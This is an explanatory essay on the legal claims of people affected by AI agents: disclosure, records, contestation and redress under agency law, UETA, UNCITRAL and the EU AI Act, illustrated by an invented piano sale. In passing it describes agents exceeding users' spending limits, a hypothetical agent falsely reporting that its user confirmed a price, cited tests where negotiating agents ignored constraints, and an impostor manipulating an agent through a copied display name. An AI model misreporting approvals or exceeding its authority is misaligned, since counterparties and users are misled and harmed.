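# What people on the other side of an AI agent's actions are owed

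## The people an AI agent deals with and the four things they may claim

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing records, without that person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers and sort job applications, and individuals use them to handle email and book travel. Many of these actions affect someone else, such as a seller, a job applicant or a stranger who receives an email. This person did not choose the agent, cannot instruct it, and may not know it is involved.

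What such a person can expect depends on several bodies of law, including contract law, consumer law, data protection law and the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI systems. The rules differ between the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and many were written before software could bargain.

### The agent and the people around it

A chatbot can write a holiday itinerary, but nothing changes until a human acts on it, whereas an AI agent can book the trip itself. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI in this way.

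The AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as one kind of "AI system", a term the Act does define, and lists five working features. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks; uses outside tools such as databases and web browsers; carries out intermediate steps without a human approving each one; changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or making a payment; and adjusts its plan to the results. Agents vary in autonomy, and a person confirms every action of the least autonomous ones. These raise fewer new problems for outsiders, because a human has looked at each message before it goes out.

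An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that may instruct it. The word comes from agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act for them and under their control, and the other consents. Because software cannot consent, Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, warn against equating AI agents with human ones, though they find agency law a good guide to what can go wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also starts from agency law but argues that it has limits, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. "Principal" is therefore best read as the name of a role, which leaves open whether the legal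 consequences of having a human agent also follow.

Two more roles come from the AI Act. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define "authority" as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. An employee who runs the firm's agent on the firm's instructions is not a separate deployer. A firm that builds and uses its own chatbot is both provider and deployer.

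The roles in agency law do not correspond one-to-one with those in the AI Act. A bank whose agent answers account holders is a principal under agency law and a deployer under the Act, and it is also a provider if it built the agent. A private person whose assistant haggles over a second-hand sofa is a principal but not a deployer. The company that sells the assistant has duties under the Act whether or not the user is a deployer.

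Everyone an agent deals with or affects, other than its principal, is a third party. Computer scientists have written little about third parties. Their standard model includes only the agent and the programmer or user who sets its goal, and Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call what is missing the "disclosure problem". A seller wants to know who the buyer is because the value of a sale depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Under agency law, a human agent who conceals the principal's identity or existence becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can hold at least one person to it. But nobody can collect from software, so a third party who cannot find the person behind an AI agent may have no one to turn to except the provider, if the provider can be found.

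### Four kinds of third party

The most familiar case is a customer dealing with a firm's agent. Nannini and colleagues, in their survey of agent types, describe a customer-service agent that looks up the order history, writes the reply, and can itself process a refund or change the order. The customer knows the firm and usually has a receipt. Problems arise when the agent promises something the firm will not honour, or when the customer needs a human and cannot get past the agent.

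A counterparty is a third party who is bargaining or contracting with the agent's principal. Customers often fit this description too, but the harder cases involve an agent whose sender is unknown. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots, some of them AI agents, that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations for a fee. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses the evening's takings on that table. Without a card or other guarantee behind the booking, it can pursue only the bot's developer, if it can work out who that is.

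Some people are the subject of a decision but may never communicate with the agent. For example, a recruitment agent can screen CVs, rank the candidates and draft the rejection emails. If no human is meaningfully involved, the result is an automated decision, and the applicant may have rights that a disappointed seller lacks.

Bystanders are people whom an agent contacts or harms although they had no business with its principal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that edits a record several colleagues share. The diners who pay more because a bot took the table first are also bystanders. Bystanders are easy to overlook because no message or account connects them to the agent. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding standard for governments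 and companies, counts them as "stakeholders", a term that includes people whom AI systems affect only indirectly.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. For example, a customer whose refund the agent refuses is also the subject of a decision. The positions still matter because legal rights often depend on them rather than on the size of the loss. A rejected applicant may be able to demand human review, while a bystander who lost more may first have to find a rule that covers bystanders.

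### Disclosure, records, contestation and redress

Third parties may claim four things. Disclosure means telling them that a machine is acting, for whom, and with what authority. A record is stored evidence of what an agent did, on whose authority and on what information. Contestation means disputing the agent's act or decision with someone who can change it. Redress is whatever puts a wrong right, which may be a correction, a cancellation, fulfillment of a promise, or money.

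Each claim depends on the one before it. A person who does not know that an agent acted cannot ask for its record. Without the record, a person who complains has only their memory to rely on, while the other side has a log that only it can read. Without an effective challenge, a company will seldom have a reason to pay, or a court to order payment.

Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through a longer chain: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery, contestation. A checkpoint is a moment when someone can still stop the action, and validation is a check of the result by someone or something other than the agent. They argue that the chain can break even when every part of it exists somewhere. An operator may hold a complete technical log while the affected person has no notice, no way to seek a correction, and no identifier that both they and the company can use to refer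 to the action. Without that identifier, the person can't say which action they are complaining about, so a published right to complain is of little use to them.

Engineers want the whole trajectory of an agent's steps, but an affected third party may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. A full log could expose other people's data or a company's proprietary methods, so a claim to records need not cover the full log.

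The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with more member states than the EU, drew up a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence that covers all four claims. States must seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people who interact with an AI system are told that it is not human. They must also ensure that relevant information about a system and its use is recorded, that affected people can get enough of this information to contest a decision, and that those people can complain to an authority and obtain an effective remedy. The duties on information apply only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and the duty on remedies applies only to violations of those rights. An unlawful refusal of a job might therefore qualify, but a failed sale of furniture is unlikely to.

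The OECD text applies more easily to commercial dealings, but it is not binding. Under it, companies should make people aware that they are interacting with AI, give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it, and keep their systems traceable enough that inquiries can be answered. It has no separate provision for correcting or compensating harm.

In some cases the claims depend on one another less than the definitions suggest. A court can hold a firm to a written promise even if the customer never learned that software wrote it. A regulator can act on thousands of decisions that no one complained about, and an operator who notices an error can reverse it without being asked. Still, a person who has to start the process alone will usually need disclosure first.

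### Ana's piano

An invented sale illustrates the parties and the claims. Ana lists a piano for €900. She receives messages from Ben's account agreeing to buy it for €850, and she turns other buyers away. Ben then says his AI agent wrote the messages and that he had given it a limit of €600. Ana sells the piano to someone else for €700, which is €150 less than the price in the messages.

Ben is the principal and Ana is a counterparty. The company that sells the agent is its provider. The buyers Ana sent away are bystanders, though they will probably never know it.

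Ana received disclosure late, and from the one person whom it helps. She had known whose account she was writing to, but not that a machine was writing back or that it had a limit. She has a record of the messages, but Ben or the provider holds the instruction about €600. Until she sees it, she cannot tell whether Ben set the limit beforehand, invented it afterwards, or typed the messages himself and regretted the price. Contesting the outcome is also awkward, because a private buyer has no complaints department. She can argue with Ben, try the platform if there is one, or go to court over €150.

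The outcome then depends largely on attribution, the legal rule that treats a program's output as a particular person's act. If the law treats the messages as Ben's own, his private limit may not matter. Even if the agent had no permission to go above €600, a court might hold Ben to the price because of apparent authority, which arises when a principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised.

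Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about online commerce. Shops already demand a card or a bank account, a financial institution vouches for the payment, and a chargeback can undo many mistakes. Orders also carry the buyer's details through APIs, the structured interfaces that let one program send data to another. But they acknowledge that an agent may negotiate or make promises before any of these checks take place. This happened in Ana's sale, where she gave up her other buyers because of a message, before anyone had asked Ben for a card.

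Now suppose that Ben is a dealer who buys and sells pianos for a living, and that the prices and messages stay the same. He is now a deployer under the AI Act. Under consumer law he is a trader, meaning someone acting in the course of business, and that law places its duties on traders. The AI Act's duty to make an agent disclose that it is a machine is the same whether or not Ben is a dealer, because it falls on the provider. The line between a private person and a professional is not sharp, either. The European Commission's published answers on the Act, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, treat a person who regularly gains an economic benefit from an activity as professional. Someone who restores and sells a few pianos a year from a garage could well count as professional without thinking of himself as a dealer.

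The two versions look identical to Ana. Her rights may depend on who sent the agent, but she has to decide whether to turn away the other buyers before she can find out.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what somebody owes and to whom, but not whether anyone complies. Official guidance also needs some care, because the European Commission describes its guidelines on the AI Act as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Decided cases show who had to pay on particular facts and why. But they come from people who knew enough to bring a claim, so they are a poor sample for studying people who don't.

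Arguments can show which duties follow from which premises, such as the premise that whoever benefits from an agent should bear the cost of its errors. They can't establish how often those errors occur, which is a factual question. Experiments are better for isolating causes. A researcher can tell half the participants that they are dealing with a machine, say nothing to the other half, and compare what they do, although the stakes in a study are usually lower than in real dealings. Surveys record what people say they want or expect, which may differ from how they behave.

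An audit checks what an outsider can find out about real products. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents, chosen for their technical detail, and limit their conclusions to what is publicly visible. A company may have an appeals process that it never describes, or its published process may not work. Incident reports prove that a harm can happen and sometimes explain how. They cannot establish a rate, because nobody has counted how often agents acted without causing harm, or how often the injured person did not pursue the matter. If Ana decides that €150 is not worth the trouble, her sale will not appear in any judgment, and probably not in any incident database.

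## Agency and contract law: when the sender is bound by what the agent agrees

Lawyers can conclude in two ways that the messages from Ben's account are his own and that he owes Ana her €150. The first is to apply the rules on human agents, which courts developed over centuries of disputes about brokers, employees and ships' captains. The second is to treat the program as a tool, so that its messages count as messages from the person using it. Both approaches will usually make Ben liable, but they differ on whom Ana could sue if she couldn't find him and on what happens when the program makes something up.

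### What a third party gets when the agent is human

American courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) on agency law, although it is not binding by itself. English law has close equivalents of the Restatement's main rules.

An agent with actual authority binds the principal. Under §2.01, agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. Instructions never cover everything, so §2.02 extends that authority to whatever they imply. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100 without naming a courier. The agent may pick a $95 service over a $75 one that seems less reliable. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded their authority and would then owe the principal the extra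 $50.

Apparent authority (§2.03) exists because a third party can't see these instructions. The principal is liable if the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace this belief to something the principal said or did. Suppose a company gives an employee the title "VP of Operations", business cards and purchase orders. A supplier who takes a large order from that employee can hold the company to it, even if the company had privately forbidden such orders. Under §3.11, apparent authority continues after the company withdraws its permission, until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the employee has authority. A firm that dismisses its buyer without telling anyone may therefore have to pay for the buyer's next order.

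However, the belief that an agent has authority must rest on something the principal said or did. Under *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. Otherwise, anyone could bind a stranger by claiming to work for them.

Under estoppel (§2.05), a person who never presented anyone as their agent can still be liable to a third party who believed a deal was on that person's account. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and not taken reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have had good reason to change position because of the belief, and have done so, for example by turning away other buyers.

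A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, either expressly or by conduct, such as keeping and using the goods. Lawyers call this ratification. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, expect courts to ask about ratification when an AI shopping service exceeds what its customer allowed. A third party can't count on it, because the principal decides whether to ratify, and Ben would be unlikely to ratify a price he is trying to escape.

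All these rules concern the principal's liability. Whether the agent is also liable depends on what the third party knew. The table assumes the agent had authority.

| What the third party knows | Who is a party to the contract if the agent is human | What is left if the agent is software |
|---|---|---|
| That there is a principal, and who it is (disclosed principal, §6.01) | The principal, and normally not the agent | The principal, so little changes |
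| That there is a principal, but not who it is (unidentified principal, §6.02) | The principal and normally also the agent | A principal whose name the third party does not have |
| Nothing about a principal (undisclosed principal, §6.03) | The agent, and normally also the principal | A principal whom the third party has no reason to look for |

Under §2.06, an undisclosed principal also can't rely on private instructions that limit the agent's authority if a third party who knew about the principal would reasonably have believed the agent had more authority.

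The last protection applies when the agent had no power to bind the principal. People who claim to contract for someone else implicitly promise that they have the authority to do so, as Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*. If the promise is false, they are liable under §6.10 for the third party's loss, including the benefit it expected from the deal. They are not liable if the principal ratifies the contract, if they gave notice that they were not promising this, or if the third party knew that they lacked authority.

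Together, these rules nearly always give the third party somebody to sue. Riedl and Desai explain that commerce needs this because sellers would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the good deals their agents made and disown the bad ones.

### Which of these rules survive when the agent is software

Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law excludes machines and computer programs from the definition of an agent, even when they serve as go-betweens. One reason is that agency requires the agent's consent. Another difficulty is that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could instead consider what a sensible human would have understood from the sender's instructions, but that would be a new test.

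Apparent authority is easier to apply to AI agents. The Restatement's definition covers an "agent or other actor", and it depends on the third party's belief and the principal's conduct, which can be established without examining the program. Estoppel is easier to apply for the same reason.

The warranty of authority doesn't work for AI agents. A program has no money and no legal personality, so it can't give a warranty and nobody can sue it for breaking one. The rules that make an agent a party to the contract fail for the same reason. The rules that make the principal liable mostly still work, but third parties lose the ability to hold the agent liable, which they need most when they can't identify the principal or when the principal turns out not to be liable.

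Stern and Greenwood argue that although the software is not a legal agent, the business that operates it for a customer might be one. A court would consider, among other things, how the customer set up the service and what terms they agreed to. Stern and Greenwood are mainly concerned with the customer's claim against that business. But if a court accepted their argument, the business might also owe the warranty of authority to people like Ana, who would then have a solvent defendant.

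### Agents without authority in civil law

Most of continental Europe uses civil law, which relies more on codes than on precedents. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, summarises the usual rule: an act beyond a representative's powers generally doesn't bind the principal unless the representative had apparent authority. The French Civil Code (Article 1156) makes an exception for a third party who legitimately believed in the representative's powers, particularly because of what the principal said or did. This is close to the American position.

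German law is more precise about what the representative owes. Under §177 of the Civil Code, a contract that someone makes for another person without authority has no effect until that person approves it. Without that approval, §179 lets the third party choose between performance and damages from a representative who knew they lacked authority. A representative who did not know owes only the loss the third party suffered by relying on the supposed authority. The representative owes nothing if the third party should have known that the authority was missing. The American warranty does not distinguish between agents who knew they lacked authority and agents who did not. Both systems impose this liability on a person, so neither can impose it on software.

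The civil-law rule can leave third parties worse off when applied to AI agents. Rida concludes that if an agent exceeds clear instructions, nobody can enforce the act against the user, and third parties have recourse against the tool's provider instead. Ana, however, has no contract with that provider. The conclusion also fits poorly with Rida's own description of an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will. If the program is only Ben's means of expression, it has no powers to exceed, and the question is what Ben appeared to say.

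### The program as a tool

American legislatures largely took this second view before anyone had an AI agent. In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. In UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that someone uses to start actions or respond to messages without an individual's review. The term is unfortunate, because the official comments describe such a program as a tool with no will of its own. A person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

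Section 14 of UETA allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. It also allows a program to form a contract with a human, and the comments give the example of a customer who orders books from a website where a machine takes and confirms the order. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which a party may prove in any manner, for example by showing that a password system worked. The drafters' introduction states that a machine's actions bind whoever uses it, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

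UETA is designed to remove obstacles to electronic trade without changing the substance of contract law, including most of the law of mistake. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their behaviour. A seller who invokes UETA can therefore defeat the objection that no human approved the deal, but must still show that the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance.

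The drafters also assumed that a program would stay within its preset programming. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they suggested that courts could then read the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. This is a good reason to think today's AI agents are "electronic agents", but it does not settle who should bear the loss when one does something that nobody programmed or wanted.

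The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has similar provisions. Its definition of an electronic agent, which GovInfo publishes, depends on whether an individual reviewed the action at the time, so reading the log a week later makes no difference. Under the text on Justia, no one may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, so courts have to look to other law, such as UETA or the common law.

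Section 10 of UETA, which Maine's version in Counsel Stack's *Maine Statutes* follows, lets an individual dealing with somebody else's program undo the effect of their own error if the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Once they learn of the error, they must promptly tell the other side that they did not mean to be bound and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They must also not have benefited from what they received. If Ana types €85 when she means €850, and Ben's agent accepts within a second without asking her to check the figure, she can cancel as long as she meets these conditions.

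Ben can't use this right to escape the €850 price, because he didn't make the error in dealing with Ana's program. The right also doesn't help when two programs deal with each other, unless an individual's slip caused the problem. In those cases the parties fall back on the ordinary law of mistake, which lawmakers designed for people.

### UNCITRAL's rule for unexpected actions

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses the gap more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade legislation, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a country enacts it. It covers systems that run "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner", including AI models whose output nobody can predict exactly.

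Article 7 attributes an automated system's action as the parties have agreed, for instance by accepting a marketplace's rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), still a working draft in May 2026, provides standard terms for deals between businesses. Without an agreement, Article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, which may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from the deal. That person need not have known what the system was doing, and a surprising outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

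Attribution only identifies the person behind an action. Other rules determine whether the action created a contract and what anyone owes. UNCITRAL also left the law of agency in place, because the person using the system may be acting for someone else, as when an employee runs a purchasing program for a company.

By default, then, people who use automated systems in trade bear the risk of what those systems produce. Article 8 softens this, but it is optional, since some of those involved in the drafting thought that existing contract law already dealt with the problem. Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on an action if two conditions are both met:

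- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

A strange output therefore counts only if the other side had reason to notice that something had gone wrong. The rule also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. Similarly, in ordinary contract law, courts are reluctant to let someone take advantage of an offer that is obviously a mistake. *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case, concerned trades that software had made at wildly abnormal prices.

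UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information about automated systems and decided against it. Article 9 of the Model Law only preserves any such duty in other laws. Examples raised during drafting included the identity of whoever deploys the system, a notice that a person is dealing with a machine, operation logs and information about malfunctions. A country that enacted only the Model Law would settle whose contract it is but would not entitle Ana to any of this information.

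### Ana's €150 under both routes

The piano sale happens somewhere in the eurozone, so neither the Restatement nor UETA would govern it. Applying them anyway shows how the two routes work.

Under agency law, if Ben really did set a limit of €600, the program had no actual authority for €850. Apparent authority fits poorly even though Ben gave the program control of his account, because it concerns a third party's belief that some other actor may speak for the principal. Ana thought she was writing to Ben and had no idea that another actor was involved. The doctrines on undisclosed principals assume that the third party knows the agent but not the principal, which is the reverse of Ana's situation.

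Estoppel fits her case better. Ana believed that the deal was on Ben's account, and she turned away other buyers because of it. Ben caused that belief, arguably carelessly, by letting a program write in his name without checking that it kept to his limit. But she might recover less under estoppel if the court compensates only the harm from her change of position. She later sold for €700, so if the best of the buyers she turned away had offered €780, relying on Ben's messages cost her €80. If nobody had offered more than €700, it cost her nothing.

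Treating the program as a tool makes the analysis shorter. Ben used the program to negotiate, so its messages are his, and "€850 is fine" is his acceptance. The usual measure of damages for a seller puts her where she would have been if the buyer had paid. Here that is €150, the €850 price minus the €700 she received from the resale, provided that €700 was a reasonable resale price. Any extra costs of the second sale would be added.

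Article 8 would not help Ben, even in a country that had enacted it. He might persuade a court that he could not have expected his agent to ignore a clear limit. But he would also have to show that Ana knew or should have known that the price surprised him, and €850 is an ordinary offer for a piano listed at €900. If the agent had offered €8,500, Ana should have suspected a misplaced decimal point, and she could not have relied on the offer.

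The missing record of Ben's instruction therefore matters less than it first appears. On the tool route, Ana doesn't need it, because a limit that Ben never mentioned to her is not part of what he said. On the agency route, the limit defeats only actual authority. She would need the record if Ben relied on Article 8, or if she wanted to show that he had authorised the price.

If the agent had instead used an anonymous account, "pianofan22", and never mentioned Ben, he would still be liable in principle, and his private limit would still be no defence. A human agent would be liable too, so Ana could demand her €150 from the person who wrote to her. With a software agent, she has a good claim but doesn't know whom to bring it against, so the law of attribution is of little use to her unless Ben's identity is disclosed.

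A business that puts a chatbot on its own website is less able to make such arguments, because the customer knows whose site it is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's incorrect advice about fares.

### A notice that offers need confirmation

Ben could have avoided most of this by having the assistant say at the start of the conversation, "I am an AI assistant. Ben has to confirm any price before it is final."

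Under agency law, Ana could then no longer reasonably believe that the assistant had authority to close the deal, or justify turning away other buyers because of its messages. Under the tool approach, the messages would still be Ben's, but he would have told her that no price was final. A later "€850 is fine" would therefore be a step in the negotiation, not an acceptance. Either way, Ana has no contract until Ben confirms, and if she turns the other buyers away before then, she bears the €150 loss.

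The notice has to reach Ana before the parties agree, because a later notice can't undo the contract. A line in Ben's profile, or in the terms of the company that sells the assistant, helps him only if Ana had reason to read it. If Ben had already bought four pianos from her through the same assistant without ever confirming, she could reasonably think that he no longer meant what the notice said.

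The case is harder if the agent gives the notice and later writes, falsely, "Ben has confirmed." Under the agency rules, an agent's own claim to have approval is not enough. Ana would have to point to something Ben did, such as giving the program control of the only channel through which he could confirm anything. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the false confirmation is Ben's statement, even if it surprises him. The tool approach protects Ana better here. It also seems fairer, since Ben chose a system that could write such a sentence and Ana could not check it.

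The notice puts Ben at a disadvantage, because a seller who reads it will keep talking to other buyers and may well sell to one of them while Ben is asleep.

### Can payment systems do the work of disclosure?

Riedl and Desai also see the disclosure problem in how companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty in this training covers giving accurate information and admitting uncertainty, but it has not included telling a seller whom the agent represents. The omission mattered little when models only chatted, because a chat usually involves no third party. With agents, it lets a dishonest user have an agent make risky deals, then honour the ones that turn out well and deny any connection with the rest.

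One proposal is for developers to train agents to disclose their principals. A restaurant that wants to keep out resellers, for example, could still welcome an agent that shows it is booking for a regular customer. Supporters of the proposal warn that courts may hold developers liable for agents that hide their principals, and expect courts to treat companies that act early more favourably. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeit goods and, in their account, won a lawsuit against the jeweller Tiffany because of this.

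For ordinary online purchases, though, Desai and Riedl think card checks and APIs already do much of this. For instance, an agent that tries to spend more than its user's credit limit will fail. In their later article, they call some technical controls arguably stronger than the penalties that discipline human agents, because a program can't misuse a system it can't access.

This is convincing about the seller's risk of non-payment. But a payment check shows only that the buyer can pay, not that they wanted to. With a credit limit of €5,000, it wouldn't catch an €850 piano the buyer never wanted.

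Chargebacks, which Riedl and Desai count among the safeguards, mainly protect the buyer. They write that the bank can often reverse a payment when the principal believes the agent exceeded its authority. Yet apparent authority exists to let the seller keep the benefit of the deal in that situation. A seller with a valid contract may therefore lose the money and have to argue about it afterwards. A shop that handles thousands of orders can treat this as a cost of doing business, but a private seller who has already handed over a piano has to try to get it back.

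A better technical fix would show the seller the agent's limits before she relies on the agent. Rida describes one that the EU is introducing through eIDAS 2, its revised rules on digital identity. A user's digital wallet can hold an electronic attestation that a particular agent may spend up to a stated amount for the user, and a merchant can verify it online. Rida expected the system to arrive gradually. Attestations would protect both sides, since Ana could see that Ben exists and that his agent's limit is €600. She would have no claim to €850, but she would have had no reason to turn anyone away.

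### How far the comparison with human agents holds

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues reject the comparison between AI agents and human agents for three reasons. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all shape what an AI agent does. An AI agent can't reliably perform the duties that a human agent owes to a principal, such as loyalty and obedience. And the threat of liability doesn't deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

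They cite tests by Zhu and colleagues in which negotiating agents routinely departed from their users' constraints. If such failures are common, a user like Ben can hardly call them unforeseeable in his defence, and the first condition of Article 8 becomes hard to meet. They also cite a case from Shapira and colleagues in which an impostor obtained administrator access to an agent's system by copying the owner's display name. A counterparty who similarly tricks an agent into a bad deal has no reasonable belief in the agent's authority, so the counterparty's claim would fail under either approach.

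Much of the argument, however, concerns what an agent owes its user. Ana needs a rule that holds Ben to the statements she received from his account, whether or not his agent is loyal to him. Such a rule can rest entirely on Ben's conduct. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, calls the protection of third parties a major and often overlooked aim of agency law. The comparison can help decide who should pay even if it doesn't accurately describe the program.

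The earlier version also shows how easily people mistake their legal position. Someone who asks an airline's AI agent to find a flight under $300 may feel that the agent is working for them, but in law the airline is the principal and they are at best the third party. According to the paper, a program could not be a subagent, meaning an agent whom another agent appoints, because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the user's interests ahead of the provider's. This leaves the provider as the only plausible legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. The paper warns that providers use their terms of service to limit that responsibility. Those terms could reduce what Ben can claim, but Ana never agreed to them.

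Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) focuses on developers. She calls them "shadow principals" because they keep a persistent and largely hidden influence over an agent that is supposedly acting for its user. She argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them and that their presence undermines the law's aims. Unlike Cheong and colleagues, she wants to adapt agency law to AI agents, whereas Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure as well.

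Lee's point would matter in the piano sale if, for example, the company behind Ben's assistant earned a fee on every completed purchase and had tuned the assistant to close deals quickly, which could explain the €850. Under current rules, Ana would still claim her €150 from Ben, and the company that caused the overspending would not be a party to the contract. The Model Law leaves Ben free to pursue the company, but he would have to prove how it tuned the assistant, and the company holds that evidence.

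## Consumer law and the AI Act: being told it is a machine and reaching a person

Contract law may hold Ben to what his agent wrote, but it gives Ana no right to be told that an agent is writing. In the EU, that right comes mainly from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Consumer law adds duties for businesses that use agents, and a few newer laws let customers insist on speaking to a human.

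### A duty on whoever builds the agent

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and to come no later than the first interaction. Systems on sale before August had to comply from the same day as new ones.

The duty in Article 50(1) falls only on providers, so a hotel that merely licenses a booking agent from a software company owes its guests nothing under that provision. EU product safety law similarly requires manufacturers to build in safeguards, whoever uses the product. Placing the duty on providers suits agents, because someone like Ben is unlikely to think of writing a notice himself.

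The European Commission's guidelines list four conditions for the duty to apply. The system must meet the Act's definition of AI, which excludes an ordinary out-of-office reply. Its provider must intend it for two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and the other party must be a natural person, who may be acting for a company.

An email from an agent can satisfy all of these. The Commission counts email exchanges, exchanges that the machine starts, and exchanges of one message and one reply. One of its examples of a proper notice is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. If an employee drafts an email with AI, reviews it properly and sends it, Article 50(1) requires no label, because the recipient is dealing with the employee. A firm can't avoid the label merely because an employee could have stepped in. Recipients can't see how an email was drafted or reviewed, so a missing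 label doesn't prove that a person wrote to them.

A provider relying on the exception for obvious cases must show that a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would recognise that they are dealing with a machine. The Commission would allow the exception only where such a person would have almost no doubt. A coding tool for professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. Providers also can't use the exception for a system open to the general public if its likely users include people, such as children, who would find the machine harder to recognise. An agent that writes to strangers will therefore hardly ever qualify. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent that the police use online.

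### Naming the person behind the agent

William Fry's *Part 1*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, notes that the AI Act never mentions agents. Paragraph 31 of the Commission's final guidelines places agents under Article 50(1) if they can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as booking, negotiating or buying. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. In that case, they should design and instruct it to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a natural person. William Fry thinks this expands the duty from interactions that are certain to those that are merely plausible.

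Paragraph 31 also requires an agent to disclose the person it is acting for, which would have solved Ana's problem with the anonymous account "pianofan22". Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) describes this requirement as part of the guidance that the Commission updated after publishing a draft in May.

The legal basis for requiring an AI system to name whom it acts for is thin. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines, on the content of the notice, covers only the system's artificial nature. The Commission justifies the extra requirement by the need for transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable. Those are good reasons, but the guidelines are not binding, and a provider could argue in court that the Act does not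 require a name.

Regulators may still insist that agents disclose their users. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the guidelines as intended to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, and William Fry expects those authorities to follow them closely. A provider whose agents conceal their users would therefore risk a dispute with its regulator, although the provider might win.

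Paragraph numbers refer to the text of 20 July 2026, which the Commission first approved as a draft. The guidelines are available in 23 languages on their official web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which gives 5 November as the date of its last update.

Paragraph 31 requires an agent to give a name but not the limits of its authority, such as Ben's €600 limit, which a counterparty may need to know. Digital identity wallets could show the counterparty that limit, but the Commission mentions them only as one possible means of disclosure.

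The notice has to reach people during the interaction, and one prominent notice at the start is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, a general statement that a website uses AI, and the bare word "assistant" are all insufficient. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling, insurance and financial advice, and the system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. A notice that Ben must confirm any price his AI assistant agrees to gives both facts that paragraph 31 requires and also discloses a limit on the agent's authority.

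National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, are the main enforcers of Article 50. The European Commission's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, so a complaint about an assistant from one of the big model developers would probably end up there. According to the Commission's published answers, the AI Office is also responsible for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

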